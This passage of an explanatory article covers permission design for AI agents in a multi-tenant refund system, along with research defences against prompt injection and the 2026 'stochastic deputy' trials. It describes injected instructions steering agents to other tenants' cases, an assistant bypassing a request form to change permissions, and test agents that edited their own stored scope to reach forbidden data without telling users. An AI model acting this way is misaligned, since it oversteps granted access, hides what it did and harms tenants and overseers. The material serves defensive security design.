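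A designer can also have a proxy, an intermediary program, attach the token to outgoing requests, so that the agent never sees the token and can't leak it. But a proxy that attaches credentials to every request the agent makes is, in Thakker's words, "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". So the proxy also has to check each request against the run's permissions.

### Two names in one token

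Harness's token identifies the person. OAuth token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, can produce a token that also identifies the agent. The agent's software sends a subject token representing Ana and an actor token representing the case agent to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The software can also state which service the new token is for and what access the token should allow. If the server grants the request, it returns a token whose "sub" field names Ana and whose "act" field, short for actor, names the agent.

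The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Ana. A product that supports token exchange may therefore produce logs that don't show the agent, so a buyer should ask which kind of token it issues.

What the token permits is a separate matter. OAuth traditionally expresses it as a short string such as "refunds.write", which could apply to every case Ana handles. Rich Authorization Requests, defined in RFC 9396, replace the string with a structured description. A token for Ana's run that uses both standards might contain:

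```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "case-agent" },
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "refund_case",
      "actions": ["read", "draft_refund"],
      "identifier": "3117"
    }
  ]
}
```

A real token would also have an expiry time, the issuer's signature and a second entry for the refund policy. An entry's "type" determines which other fields it may contain, so the refund system could define a field for a maximum amount. An authorisation server must reject a type it doesn't recognise.

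Two products may use the same field to identify different parties. In RFC 8693, "sub" identifies the user, but AWS describes a custom arrangement for its Cognito login service in which "sub" identifies the agent and "onBehalfOf" identifies the user. A service that reads only "sub" would apply Ana's rights under RFC 8693 and the agent's rights under the AWS arrangement.

Recording both names lets an application refuse an agent something it might allow a person. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product manager Vivek Vuppala describes testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that the data's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request form and within seconds tried to change the permissions directly. In Vuppala's proposed design, the application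 identifies the caller as the assistant and refuses the change, even though the employee's sign-in is valid.

Vuppala's design also makes each authority valid for only one submission. If the connection fails after the system has saved a request, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The refund system needs the same rule, because an agent should retry after an error and could otherwise draft two refunds. He adds that neither OAuth standard determines what an employee may delegate. The organisation has to decide that, and the receiving system has to enforce it.

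The system also needs a rule for when the agent asks for more than its token permits. Asking Ana each time could cause consent fatigue. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. An agent that can ask Ana questions could also ask for her password. In a refund run the task is known in advance, so the system can refuse the extra request and pass the case to a clerk.

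### Handing work to another agent

Suppose the complaint in case 3117 is in Polish, and the case agent asks a translation agent for help. The translation agent needs to read one letter. It has no use for the right to draft refunds. If $E_1$ is the case agent's effective permission, the second agent's should be

$$E_2 = E_1 \cap A_2 \cap S_2$$

where $A_2$ is the translation agent's role and $S_2$ is the piece of work it receives. $E_2$ can never be larger than $E_1$, and the same holds for a third or fourth agent. Ana's rights and the tenant boundary need no new terms because $E_1$ already includes them. The second token should also expire no later than the first.

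Leaving out $E_1$ would be dangerous because a translation agent with its own account might be able to read every letter in the tenant's 5,000 cases. A case agent following an injected instruction could then request a translation of a letter from case 3171 and receive text that it could not have opened itself.

RFC 8693 can record such a chain by placing one "act" field inside another. The outer field names the current actor, the translation agent, and the inner one names the case agent. However, the standard requires receiving services to base access decisions only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor, with earlier actors recorded only for information. A service that follows the standard will therefore not apply the case agent's limits, so the authorisation server has to remove any rights beyond those limits when it issues the second token. The standard leaves this to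 the server's own rules, which a designer has to configure. According to NIST, work on a newer specification called Transaction Tokens is exploring ways to carry the authorisation along the chain so that it narrows at each step.

### One permission system or separate ones

Shipped products enforce different parts of the formula. In Harness, an agent acts as the person who triggered it and has no identity of its own, so the audit log attributes its actions to that person. For calls to outside tools, Harness adds a record of the agent, the run, the person, the parameters and the result. Without that record, the outside system would attribute the change to whoever set up the connection. Harness also applies a second intersection to these tools, so an agent can call only those on both the connection's list and its own.

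In ServiceNow's workflow software, an agent runs by default as a "dynamic user", with the identity of whoever or whatever invoked it, according to the company's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*. Role masking then limits which of that user's roles the agent may use. If an agent needs more rights than the people who invoke it, customers can instead run it as an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. Role masking does not apply to AI users, but it does apply to runs with an automated trigger, which take place in a system session with no individual user.

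ServiceNow's AI user deserves caution because the separate list that determines who may invoke the agent doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards. When the agent calls another component, the software checks that component's list against the AI user, not Ana, so her limits no longer apply. ServiceNow offers a supervised mode, which requires a person to approve a tool's action before it happens, and an agent with elevated rights seems an obvious place to use it.

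AWS recommends separate identities in every case. Each type of agent gets its own role, and an organisation-wide rule prevents agents from taking on roles meant for human operators. When an agent works for a user, its token carries the user's identity as extra information, but the agent never holds the user's credentials. The log can therefore distinguish the agent from the user it worked for. The agent is limited to the rights that it and the user both have only if the receiving service checks both of them. If the service checks only the agent, the trainee from the earlier example can still get the summary.

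System Initiative's *Tenancy and Access Control* describes the opposite approach. The company's infrastructure software applies the same permission system, roles and approval rules to people and agents. Agents log in with personal access tokens that carry the same constraints.

Leaving out the tenant boundary, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Whose identity the agent uses | What limits a run |
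|---|---|---|
| Harness | The person who triggered it | The person's rights and the token's list |
| ServiceNow, dynamic user | Whoever or whatever invoked it | The invoker's roles, after masking |
| ServiceNow, AI user | A dedicated account | The account's roles |
| AWS, on behalf of a user | Its own, with the user's identity attached | The agent's role, plus the user's rights if the receiving service checks them |
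| System Initiative | A personal access token | The same constraints as for people |

A single system is easier to maintain. If the tenant decides that every refund above 100 euros needs a second approver, an administrator writes one rule that covers agents the same day. With two systems, somebody has to remember to change both. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*, a report on a US government technology event in October 2026, includes advice to keep security policy consistent across people, devices, programs and agents.

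At the same event, Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles. Scott of Immuta likewise argues that agents should be trusted less than their users, because they may do a task in ways nobody anticipated. The experiments on unnecessary tool use support his view. An agent with the same constraints as its user can't do more than the user could, but it can still read 5,000 cases.

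These positions conflict less than they seem to, because people and agents can share a permission system without having the same rights. Harness writes permissions for agents in the same form as permissions for people, and its existing server checks apply to both. But its agents get no right to create, edit or delete anything unless someone explicitly requests it. The refund system can likewise use one set of access rules and one enforcement point for everyone, while giving the case agent a separate identity and a smaller role. This keeps most of System Initiative's simplicity and gives up only the equal rights, which are the harmful part.

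All four accounts come from the vendors, and none includes measurements of how often its design prevented damage. The preference for delegation is therefore based on the reasoning above, not on a comparison of incidents.

### What NIST has published

NIST's project on agent identity began with the concept paper of February 2026, which proposed linking agents to specific users so that someone remains accountable. Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside organisations, excluding those from untrusted outside sources. They asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task. They also listed existing standards the project might use, including OAuth, SPIFFE (for giving programs cryptographic identities) and SCIM (for creating and revoking accounts across several systems).

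The August post, which draws on public comments on that paper, takes a clearer position. It says agents need their own identifiers, credentials and rights, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It considers existing standards a sufficient starting point for organisations. Consumer services are harder because a company may not be able to tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

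Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said the paper drew around 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, and more of them favoured extensions. NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses too.

On 27 October 2026 the project published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three co-authors, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. The component that decides what the agent attempts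 should be separate from the one that decides what it may do. Delegation with a per-run token fits these principles well, but a borrowed login fails the first because it gives the agent no identity of its own.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans laboratory demonstrations, followed by a practice guide with example systems, and accepts comments on a rolling basis through its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* similarly says that existing frameworks can handle simple uses of agents, but that delegating authority to highly autonomous ones raises open questions. A refund run that reads one case and drafts one payment is a simple use.

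## Writing the agent's role: what it may read, create and call

The designer should build the case agent's role from the steps of the refund workflow. The role then starts empty, so if the designer forgets a right, a run fails and the gap is obvious. If the designer instead copies the clerk's role and removes rights from it, any excess right they overlook stays in the role. In guidance published in July 2026, Microsoft likewise advises building agents' roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of around teams.

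### From steps to permissions

For each step, the designer writes down what the agent needs and the narrowest permission that provides it. For a run on case 3117, the list looks like this:

| Step | What the agent needs | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the complaint | The letter and the order record | Read case 3117 |
| Check for earlier refunds | The total already refunded on this order | Call a lookup tool that returns only that figure |
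| Work out what the customer is due | The refund policy | Read the refund policy |
| Translate a foreign letter | A translation | Call the translation agent with that letter |
| Propose an outcome | A place to put an amount, a reason and a reply | Create one refund draft on case 3117 |

A clerk would check for earlier refunds by opening the customer's other cases. The agent needs only the amount refunded, so a tool can search those cases and return "40 euros" without showing the agent any letters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the amount of data a tool returns to the model as a separate level of least privilege from which tools the agent can see and which values it can pass to them.

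The draft includes the reply to the customer. The system sends the reply only when an approver releases the refund, so an agent that follows a hidden instruction can't send anything out by itself.

### The five roles compared

The case agent's entries below describe one run on case 3117, after the software has applied the limits of person, task and tenant.

| Role | Read | Create | Change | Approve | Call | Grant |
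|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant administrator | User accounts | User accounts | User accounts | Nothing | Account tools | The tenant's roles, but not to themselves |
| Policy editor | All 60 operating policies | Policy versions | Unpublished versions | Publication of a version | Policy tools | Nothing |
| Case handler | All 5,000 cases and the policies for casework | Cases, notes, replies, refund drafts | Case details and status | Nothing | All case tools, including search, email and export | Part of their own rights, to one run |
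| Approver | Cases with a waiting draft, the refund policy | Reasons for rejection | Nothing | Refund drafts they neither wrote nor ordered | The payment tool | Nothing |
| Case agent | Case 3117, the refund policy | One refund draft | Nothing | Nothing | Five fixed tools | Nothing |

The agent can read only one case because its task concerns only that case. It can't create cases, since it could then open one for a refund nobody claimed. It can't write notes either, because other agents may read them later, and a manipulated agent could leave instructions in them.

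Clerks often change case details, for example to correct an address or close a finished case. Giving an agent this right is risky because a complaint could trick it into replacing the customer's payment details. An honest approver could then release the correct amount to a thief. An agent that could close cases could also hide a failed run. The workflow software closes the case after payment, so the agent doesn't need the right to close it.

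Ana passes part of her rights to a run when she starts it. But the agent doesn't need the right to grant anything, because the authorisation server issues the translation agent's token. The agent also can't edit policies, because if it could edit the refund policy, it could raise the limit it is supposed to apply.

Neither the clerk nor the agent can approve refunds. The designer should also keep other agents out of the approver role. Separation of duty gives little protection if one well-written letter can fool both parties, as it may when both are agents running the same model.

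### Drafting and committing

The agent's tool writes a payment draft with the status "waiting". A draft is a record that has no effect outside the system. Committing it pays the money, and the payment service allows only a person in the approver role to do this.

For approval to protect anyone, the system has to freeze the draft, so that the approver releases exactly the amount, recipient and reply on the screen, and cancel the approval if the draft is later edited. The screen should also show the price paid and the policy limit from the system's own records, because a misled agent can write a convincing reason for a wrong amount, and an approver who sees only that reason has little to check it against.

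*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) notes that a permitted action can still rest on outdated evidence, or arrive when reviewers have more work than the rules were designed for. Here, the parcel may turn up between the draft and the release, so the software should check the order record again before paying. If an approver needs three minutes per draft, they can review 160 drafts in an eight-hour day. An agent could produce that many in a morning, so the tenant needs to limit daily runs to what its approvers have time to review.

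### Fixed tools and limited arguments

The designer fixes the agent's tool list before the run starts, and nothing the agent reads can add to it. Agents often turn to a stronger tool after an error, which they can't do if the list doesn't contain one. But the list doesn't limit the arguments, the values an agent fills in when it calls a tool, such as a case number or an amount. An agent could still use a permitted drafting tool to create a draft for 9,000 euros on the wrong case.

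*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited three common toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but the audit found no default check on whether each call is authorised. OAuth's broad scopes cause a similar problem because, according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a server can't distinguish one action taken with a token from any other action that the token's scope permits.

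The refund system therefore needs rules on arguments as well. For a run on case 3117 under version 8 of the refund policy, they could be:

```
allow read_case       when case == 3117
allow refunded_total  when case == 3117
allow read_policy     when policy == "refund"
allow translate       when letter belongs to case 3117
allow draft_refund    when case == 3117
                      and amount <= 100
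                      and amount <= price_paid - refunded_total
                      and the run has no draft yet
refuse everything else
```

Leaving an argument out of a tool is safer than checking the value an agent supplies, so the workflow software fills in the case number and the price from its own records. The drafting tool also has no field for a bank account, because the payment goes back to the card or account the customer paid with.

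These limits determine the agent's reach:

| Principal | Cases it can read | Euros it can draft | Euros it can pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case handler, no limit on amounts | 5,000 | No ceiling | 0 |
| Case handler, one draft of up to 100 euros per case | 5,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Case agent, one run | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Case agent, 160 runs in a day | 160, one per run | 16,000 | 0 |

A hidden instruction in one complaint affects one run, so it puts one case and 100 euros at risk. A fault that affects every run, such as a misreading of the policy, puts a whole day's 16,000 euros at risk, and only the daily limit caps that amount. The zeros in the last column depend on the approvers, because if they release everything without looking, the full amount drafted is paid.

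### Four research systems

Researchers have built several systems that enforce limits like these outside the model. They differ mainly in who writes the rules, and only two have measured attack rates.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules much like the ones above. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and the software blocks any call that matches no rule. The conditions cover only the current call, so a limit of one draft per run would need a separate counter.

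In the third version of *Progent*, from May 2026, a model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the proposed rules $P'$ satisfy

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A rule change that only removes permissions takes effect at once. Any other change needs approval. For example, once an agent has found that the user's name on Slack is "alice", the rules can be narrowed from allowing messages to anyone to allowing messages only to alice. If an email containing injected instructions then causes the model to propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox, the solver detects that the rule would add permissions and holds it for approval.

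Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Attack success fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. They approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. They say task completion was maintained, with at most a marginal reduction when there was no attack, but they give the rates only in charts. On AgentDojo they also let agents use non-sensitive read-only tools freely, so that result is good evidence that argument rules stop harmful actions but weak evidence about limits on reading, which matter just as much for the case agent.

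Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, don't let a model choose permissions. The agent submits a plan, and a solver picks from the permissions that services such as Gmail already publish. Let $x_v$ be 1 if the solver selects permission $v$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\text{cost}(v)$ be the number of operations that $v$ allows. The solver finds

$$\min \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\, x_v \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{v \text{ allows } e} x_v \ge 1 \ \text{ for every planned call } e$$

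*MiniScope* can't simply choose the narrowest permission for each call, because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can each be authorised through two or more routes in the permission hierarchy. The cost formula doesn't always determine which permission is best, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that *MiniScope* doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. The user then approves the selected permissions once, for the session or permanently.

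Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications and found that it added 1 to 6% to running time. They didn't measure how often attacks succeeded or how often the agent completed its tasks. MiniScope guarantees that no call exceeds the granted permissions, but it doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it has. If the refund system published a single "draft refunds" permission, an agent holding it could draft a refund on any case.

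*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gets closer to controlling access to individual records. It arranges an application's data as a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar, and lets users grant actions on its branches. The refund system could use tenant, case and document. Application developers write a function that turns each call, with its arguments, into the permissions it requires, and the software allows the call only if the user has granted all of them. For agents that use a browser, the software hides the parts of a page that the agent may not see, but page elements that the developers forgot to map stay visible, which exposes their data.

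Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A in two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking. In the tic-tac-toe study, an agent with no permissions could not list past games. With read permission, it could list them but not delete them. The case studies show the mechanism works, but they give no rates for attack success or task completion.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework, in which central rules decide what information may flow where. SEAgent labels each tool by properties such as sensitivity and whether its output is trustworthy, then tracks how information moves between tools. One rule blocks an agent from making a moderately or highly sensitive change after it has read unfiltered outside text. Ji and colleagues wrote the rules, while a model proposed the labels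 and people corrected them.

No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. Ji and colleagues measured performance on ordinary work separately, by counting correct tool calls on API-Bank. SEAgent scored 74.7% on tasks with one tool, 71.3% with two and 67.9% with three or more, compared with 70.3%, 79.3% and 63.4% for the undefended agent. In a differently arranged test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, SEAgent averaged 68.3% and the undefended agent 73.0%.

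Because the attacks and the ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks, these scores don't measure how much useful work the rules would block in a setting full of outside text, such as the refund system. If the designer labelled complaints as unfiltered outside text and refund drafts as moderately sensitive, the rule would stop every run. The designer could label drafts as low-sensitivity instead, but this is reasonable only because an approver has to release them. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, whereas Progent blocks it.

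| System | Who writes the rules | Attack success | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, for each task; people can add fixed rules and approve widenings | 39.9% to 1.0% (AgentDojo), 70.3% to 3.9% (ASB) | Described as maintained |
| MiniScope | A solver, from services' published permissions; users approve | Not measured | Not measured |
| AC4A | Developers map calls to permissions; users grant them | Case studies only | Case studies only |
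| SEAgent | The operator; a model labels tools and people check | 39.14% to 0% (AgentDojo) | 68–75% of calls correct, against 63–79% undefended (API-Bank) |

### When a model drafts the rules

Writing rules for every possible request takes more work than most organisations will do. For automating part of that work, a solver is more reliable than the language models tested so far by Zhu and colleagues. Given an agent's plan and a list of which permissions allow which operations, a solver finds the smallest sufficient set of permissions every time, with very little computation. Zhu and colleagues gave five models the same problem. The three proprietary models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the solver in 70 to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20 to 34%, though newer models may do better.

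The models did worst where permissions overlapped or a task involved several applications. Misleading names probably contributed. In Microsoft's Outlook, for example, "Mail.Read" is not part of "Mail.ReadWrite", although the names suggest it is. People make similar mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features but requested permission to change and delete emails.

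An attacker can also influence the drafting. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile text in a tool's output could lead Progent to loosen its rules during an update. The third version of *Progent*, published two months later, describes a solver check that prevents this from happening silently, but somebody still has to reject the looser rules. AC4A has an optional mode, "YOLO", in which a model writes missing permissions and applies them without review. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log.

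An unclear request can cause an error even without an attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that PAuth has this problem because it derives permissions from the wording of a task, which can be ambiguous. The paper adds that a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended.

The refund workflow avoids most of these problems because every run has the same steps. A person can write the rules once, perhaps starting from a model's draft, and a colleague can review them. Only the case number and the amounts change between runs, and the model supplies neither of the limits. Drafting new rules for each of 5,000 cases would add a chance of error every time without saving any work.

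### Temporary rights and tired approvers

Some runs need more than the role allows. Suppose the order in case 3117 came in two parcels, and the courier's report on the second is in case 2954. A clerk can take over an occasional case like this, but if split orders are common, the designer can add a temporary right:

1. The workflow software finds the link between the two cases in the order record. The agent doesn't write the request, so a hidden instruction can't influence it.
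2. Ana sees which document the run needs and why, and approves or refuses.
3. The authorisation server issues a token for that document alone, provided that Ana may read it herself.
4. The token expires after ten minutes or when the run ends, whichever comes first.

Microsoft recommends the same pattern of a minimal basic role with short-lived additions, and warns that temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent in practice. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping privileges minimal for as long as they last. For example, the agent may be right to have access to the courier's report when it reads it, but that access is excessive if the agent still has it a minute later.

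Asking Ana for approval brings back the problem of consent fatigue. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything gets little practice at refusing. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope would ask for confirmation on 18 to 60% of them, depending on the user's habits. Few people would keep reading the prompts at the upper end of that range.

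One response is to ask for approval less often. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lists several ways to do this, including credentials limited to one task, limits that a person approves in advance and rules that grant some extra rights automatically. By grouping operations, MiniScope prompted a simulated cautious user about a quarter as often as a system that asked about each operation separately. In Progent, only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo widened the agent's access and needed approval.

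Fixed rules can also stop most attacks before anyone has to approve anything. Progent's initial rules, without updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With updates, the rate was 1.0% when every widening was approved automatically and 0% when a human reviewed each one. Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, so a tired clerk should not be expected to reach 0%. Still, approving everything raised the rate by only one percentage point compared with careful review on this benchmark.

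Releasing refunds also requires many approvals, up to 160 a day. Refunds are easier to judge than permissions, because an approver can tell whether 85 euros is fair for a late parcel but may not know what "Mail.ReadWrite" allows. Some approvers will still stop reading by mid-afternoon, but the limit of 100 euros per draft applies even then.

### Harmless roles that become harmful together

A reviewer who checks roles one at a time can approve each one and still miss a dangerous combination. Ji and colleagues cite an Android example in which one app can read a user's Gmail credentials but has no internet access, while a second app has internet access but not the credentials. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the two apps together can steal them.

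Suppose the case agent, which can read a customer's medical letter but can't send email, could also write case notes. Suppose the tenant also had an update agent that can't read letters but reads case notes every evening and emails customers about their progress. A hidden instruction could make the case agent copy the medical details into a note, and the update agent would then email them to whatever address is on the case.

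The rule that a second agent never gets more rights than the first wouldn't prevent this, because the information passes through the note and the case agent never calls the update agent. This is the main reason the case agent's role excludes notes.

Static separation of duty can forbid one principal from holding two roles, but each agent here has only one, so the designer has to check what information can flow from one role to another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing, before deployment, how the permissions of several agents combine across an organisation. SEAgent checks while agents run, and one of its rules blocks email after any agent in the chain has read highly sensitive personal data. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan makes the check part of how permissions are granted. A role sets the maximum permissions, a classifier narrows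 them to the task, and a list of forbidden combinations removes pairs of permissions that are dangerous together.

A short list of forbidden combinations is enough for the refund system. No chain of agents should be able to both read private case material and send messages without a person's approval, or to both change payment details and draft a refund. Someone has to check the list again whenever the tenant adds an agent, even one that seems unrelated to refunds.

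### What a role that is too tight costs

Tight limits can block legitimate work. Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, an older defence that runs each tool in a separate compartment and flags any tool use outside the original plan. Only 0.82% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against it. But on API-Bank tasks that needed two tools, it flagged 18.3% of harmless tasks as attacks, and its share of correct calls was 37.3%, compared with 79.3% for the undefended agent. Ji and colleagues were comparing IsolateGPT with their own system, so the exact gap deserves some caution. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge any least-privilege system by its wrongful refusals and its burden on users as well as by the attacks it stops.

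In a refund department, the direct loss is clerks' time. If 10% of 160 daily runs stop because the agent lacks something it needs, and each takes a clerk 15 minutes to finish, clerks spend four hours a day on them.

Workarounds can do more harm than that. A clerk who is tired of finishing the agent's cases might paste letters from case 2954 into case 3117 so that the agent can read them. The software would then allow the access, although the role was meant to keep those letters from the agent. Managers can more quickly give the agent a broader role. Microsoft describes teams that grant an agent a broad owner or administrator role to get a pilot project moving and never go back to narrow it.

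The best way to prevent this is to make the proper fix fast. The software should record each refusal with the step that caused it, and someone should review the list weekly while the agent is new. A clerk can handle a refusal that happens once. If the same one happens every day, the workflow has a step the designer missed, and the agent needs a narrow tool for it, like the one that returns the total of earlier refunds.

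## Keeping an agent inside one tenant

The refund system must keep each run within one tenant, so it has to determine which tenant the run belongs to. In many shared systems, the caller names the tenant. This is safe enough when the caller is an ordinary program, but a hidden instruction can lead an agent to name the wrong one.

### When the caller names the tenant

In the usual pattern, a request to list cases includes a tenant number, such as 12. The server checks that the person behind the request may work for tenant 12, then returns only that tenant's rows. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) points out that this pattern relies on an unstated assumption that the program's code determines which tenant it names, so an attacker who wants a different one has to change the code or steal a login.

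The assumption fails for an agent because a model writes the value, and anything the model has read can influence what it writes. Suppose Ben works for a service company that handles complaints for three of the 40 tenants, numbers 12, 17 and 31. He starts a run on case 3117, which belongs to tenant 12. The complaint contains a hidden instruction to fetch case 8840 from tenant 17. The agent requests that case, and the server returns it because the checks work as designed and Ben is allowed to work for tenant 17.

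One successful injection therefore puts at risk every tenant that the credential covers. For a person $p$,

$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \,\in\, \text{Tenants}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

where $\text{Tenants}(p)$ is the set of tenants $p$ may work for and $\text{Rows}(t)$ is the data of tenant $t$. Here is what that means for Ben's run:

| What limits the run | Cases the agent can read |
|---|---|
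| Ben's rights, with the agent naming the tenant | 15,000 |
| One tenant, fixed before the run starts | 5,000 |
| One case, fixed before the run starts | 1 |

Ana works for only one tenant, so the first two rows would both be 5,000 for her. An agent that has its own account for all 40 tenants and isn't limited by any person's rights could reach 200,000.

A run limited to one case still needs the tenant check, because somebody may later add a tool that applies the case limit wrongly.

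### Five design rules

Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. It has authority over more resources than the request needs, and it chooses which of them to use. It can choose differently when given identical inputs, and nothing guarantees that it chooses correctly. Like any language model, it also receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing can't rule out a wrong choice, because successful trials, however many, only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

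Their security argument therefore assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. It relies on five rules:

1. No tool has an argument that selects a tenant.
2. The server learns which tenants a request may reach only from a signed token, and ignores any other claim of identity in the request.
3. Software below the tools adds the tenant condition to every database query.
4. The condition covers every tenant-owned table in a query, including tables that the query joins to the main one.
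5. All results pass through one function that removes personal data the task doesn't need.

Under the first rule, a tool would be `list_cases(status)` instead of `list_cases(tenant, status)`. The third rule protects against developers forgetting the tenant condition. If 30 tools each use 50 tables, there are up to 1,500 places where someone could leave it out, and a missing condition produces no error.

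The software that reads the token also needs to be written carefully. During development, Baig and colleagues found that theirs accepted digits from other scripts, such as Eastern Arabic numerals. Two group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore count as the same tenant.

The fifth rule limits what an agent learns even about its own tenant. The system in the study manages hotels, and each hotel is a tenant. It masks guests' phone numbers and email addresses but keeps their names, because reception staff need to know who is arriving. In a test on 500 records, it masked every phone number. But it chooses what to mask by column name, so in the refund system it would miss a phone number that a customer wrote in a complaint.

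### The 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested the first rule in 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user was authorized to work for three hotels but was working in only one. The agent reached the data through one of three interfaces: a tool with a hotel argument that the server checked correctly, the same tool plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, or a tool with no hotel argument. They judged the outcome from the server's log, not the agent's report.

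The most revealing request was an ordinary one, in which the user asked for another hotel's figures for a comparison:

| Interface | Trials | Agent obtained another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel argument, checked by the server | 41 | 26 |
| Hotel argument plus instruction | 33 | 0 |
| No hotel argument | 56 | 12, none through the tool |

With the checked argument, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server allowed it every time. In the remaining 15 trials, three GPT-5.6 models declined to try. The user was entitled to all three hotels, so the agents that tried were arguably just being helpful, but the server could not distinguish their request from one that an attacker had planted.

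Claude Opus 5 retrieved the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without the standing instruction and in none of the 18 with it. The other 15 trials with the instruction used the GPT-5.6 models, which had declined to retrieve the data even without it. Having no failures in 33 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 10%, and the protection disappears if somebody deletes or badly rewrites the instruction.

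Openly malicious instructions succeeded far more often with some models than with others. When the hotel argument was available, they succeeded in 27 of 36 trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18 of 36 with GPT-5.4-mini, but in none of 26 with Claude and none of 30 with the GPT-5.6 models. A company could therefore change its risk by switching models, even if its own code stays the same. Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials of these attacks with the other two interfaces. This result adds little, because all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6 models, and the same attacks had failed on those models even with the hotel argument.

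Removing the argument made it impossible to request another hotel's data through the tool. In 12 of 56 trials, agents got the data anyway, because the test setup stored the record of their permitted scope where they could change it. None of these agents told the user. The first rule therefore needs the second, which protects the scope with a signature. When Baig and colleagues sent the live server requests with missing, altered or unsigned credentials, it refused them all. They didn't test whether it accepted valid credentials.

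In the refund system, neither the agent nor any tool it can use should be able to change whatever determines a run's tenant. A proxy that holds the token outside the agent's environment meets this requirement, as long as the agent can't reach the data any other way.

### From a person's tenants to one tenant

The main guarantee in *The Stochastic Deputy* is weaker than a reader might assume. For any sequence of tool calls $\sigma$ in a session of person $p$, it promises that

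$$\text{Rows}(\sigma) \subseteq \bigcup_{t \,\in\, \text{Tenants}(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

The right-hand side is the same union that described the original problem, so the guarantee keeps Ben's agent out of the other 37 tenants but lets it move among his three. If a tool has to work on one of several permitted tenants, the design lets the agent choose from a list, which restores part of the choice that the first rule took away from the model. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that a log of tables read would not show a wrong choice within that list.

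The best time to bind a run to one tenant is when the authorisation server issues the token. The workflow looks up case 3117, finds that it belongs to tenant 12 and checks that Ben may work for that tenant. The token then names tenant 12 and case 3117, and the agent cannot influence either value. In the formula for effective permission, $T$ now covers only tenant 12 instead of everything Ben may see.

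This makes comparing tenants less convenient. If Ben needs a comparison, he can run a report himself, or a designer can build a separate tool that returns only totals. A few tasks need access to three tenants, but that doesn't justify giving it to every refund run.

### In the database or in the application

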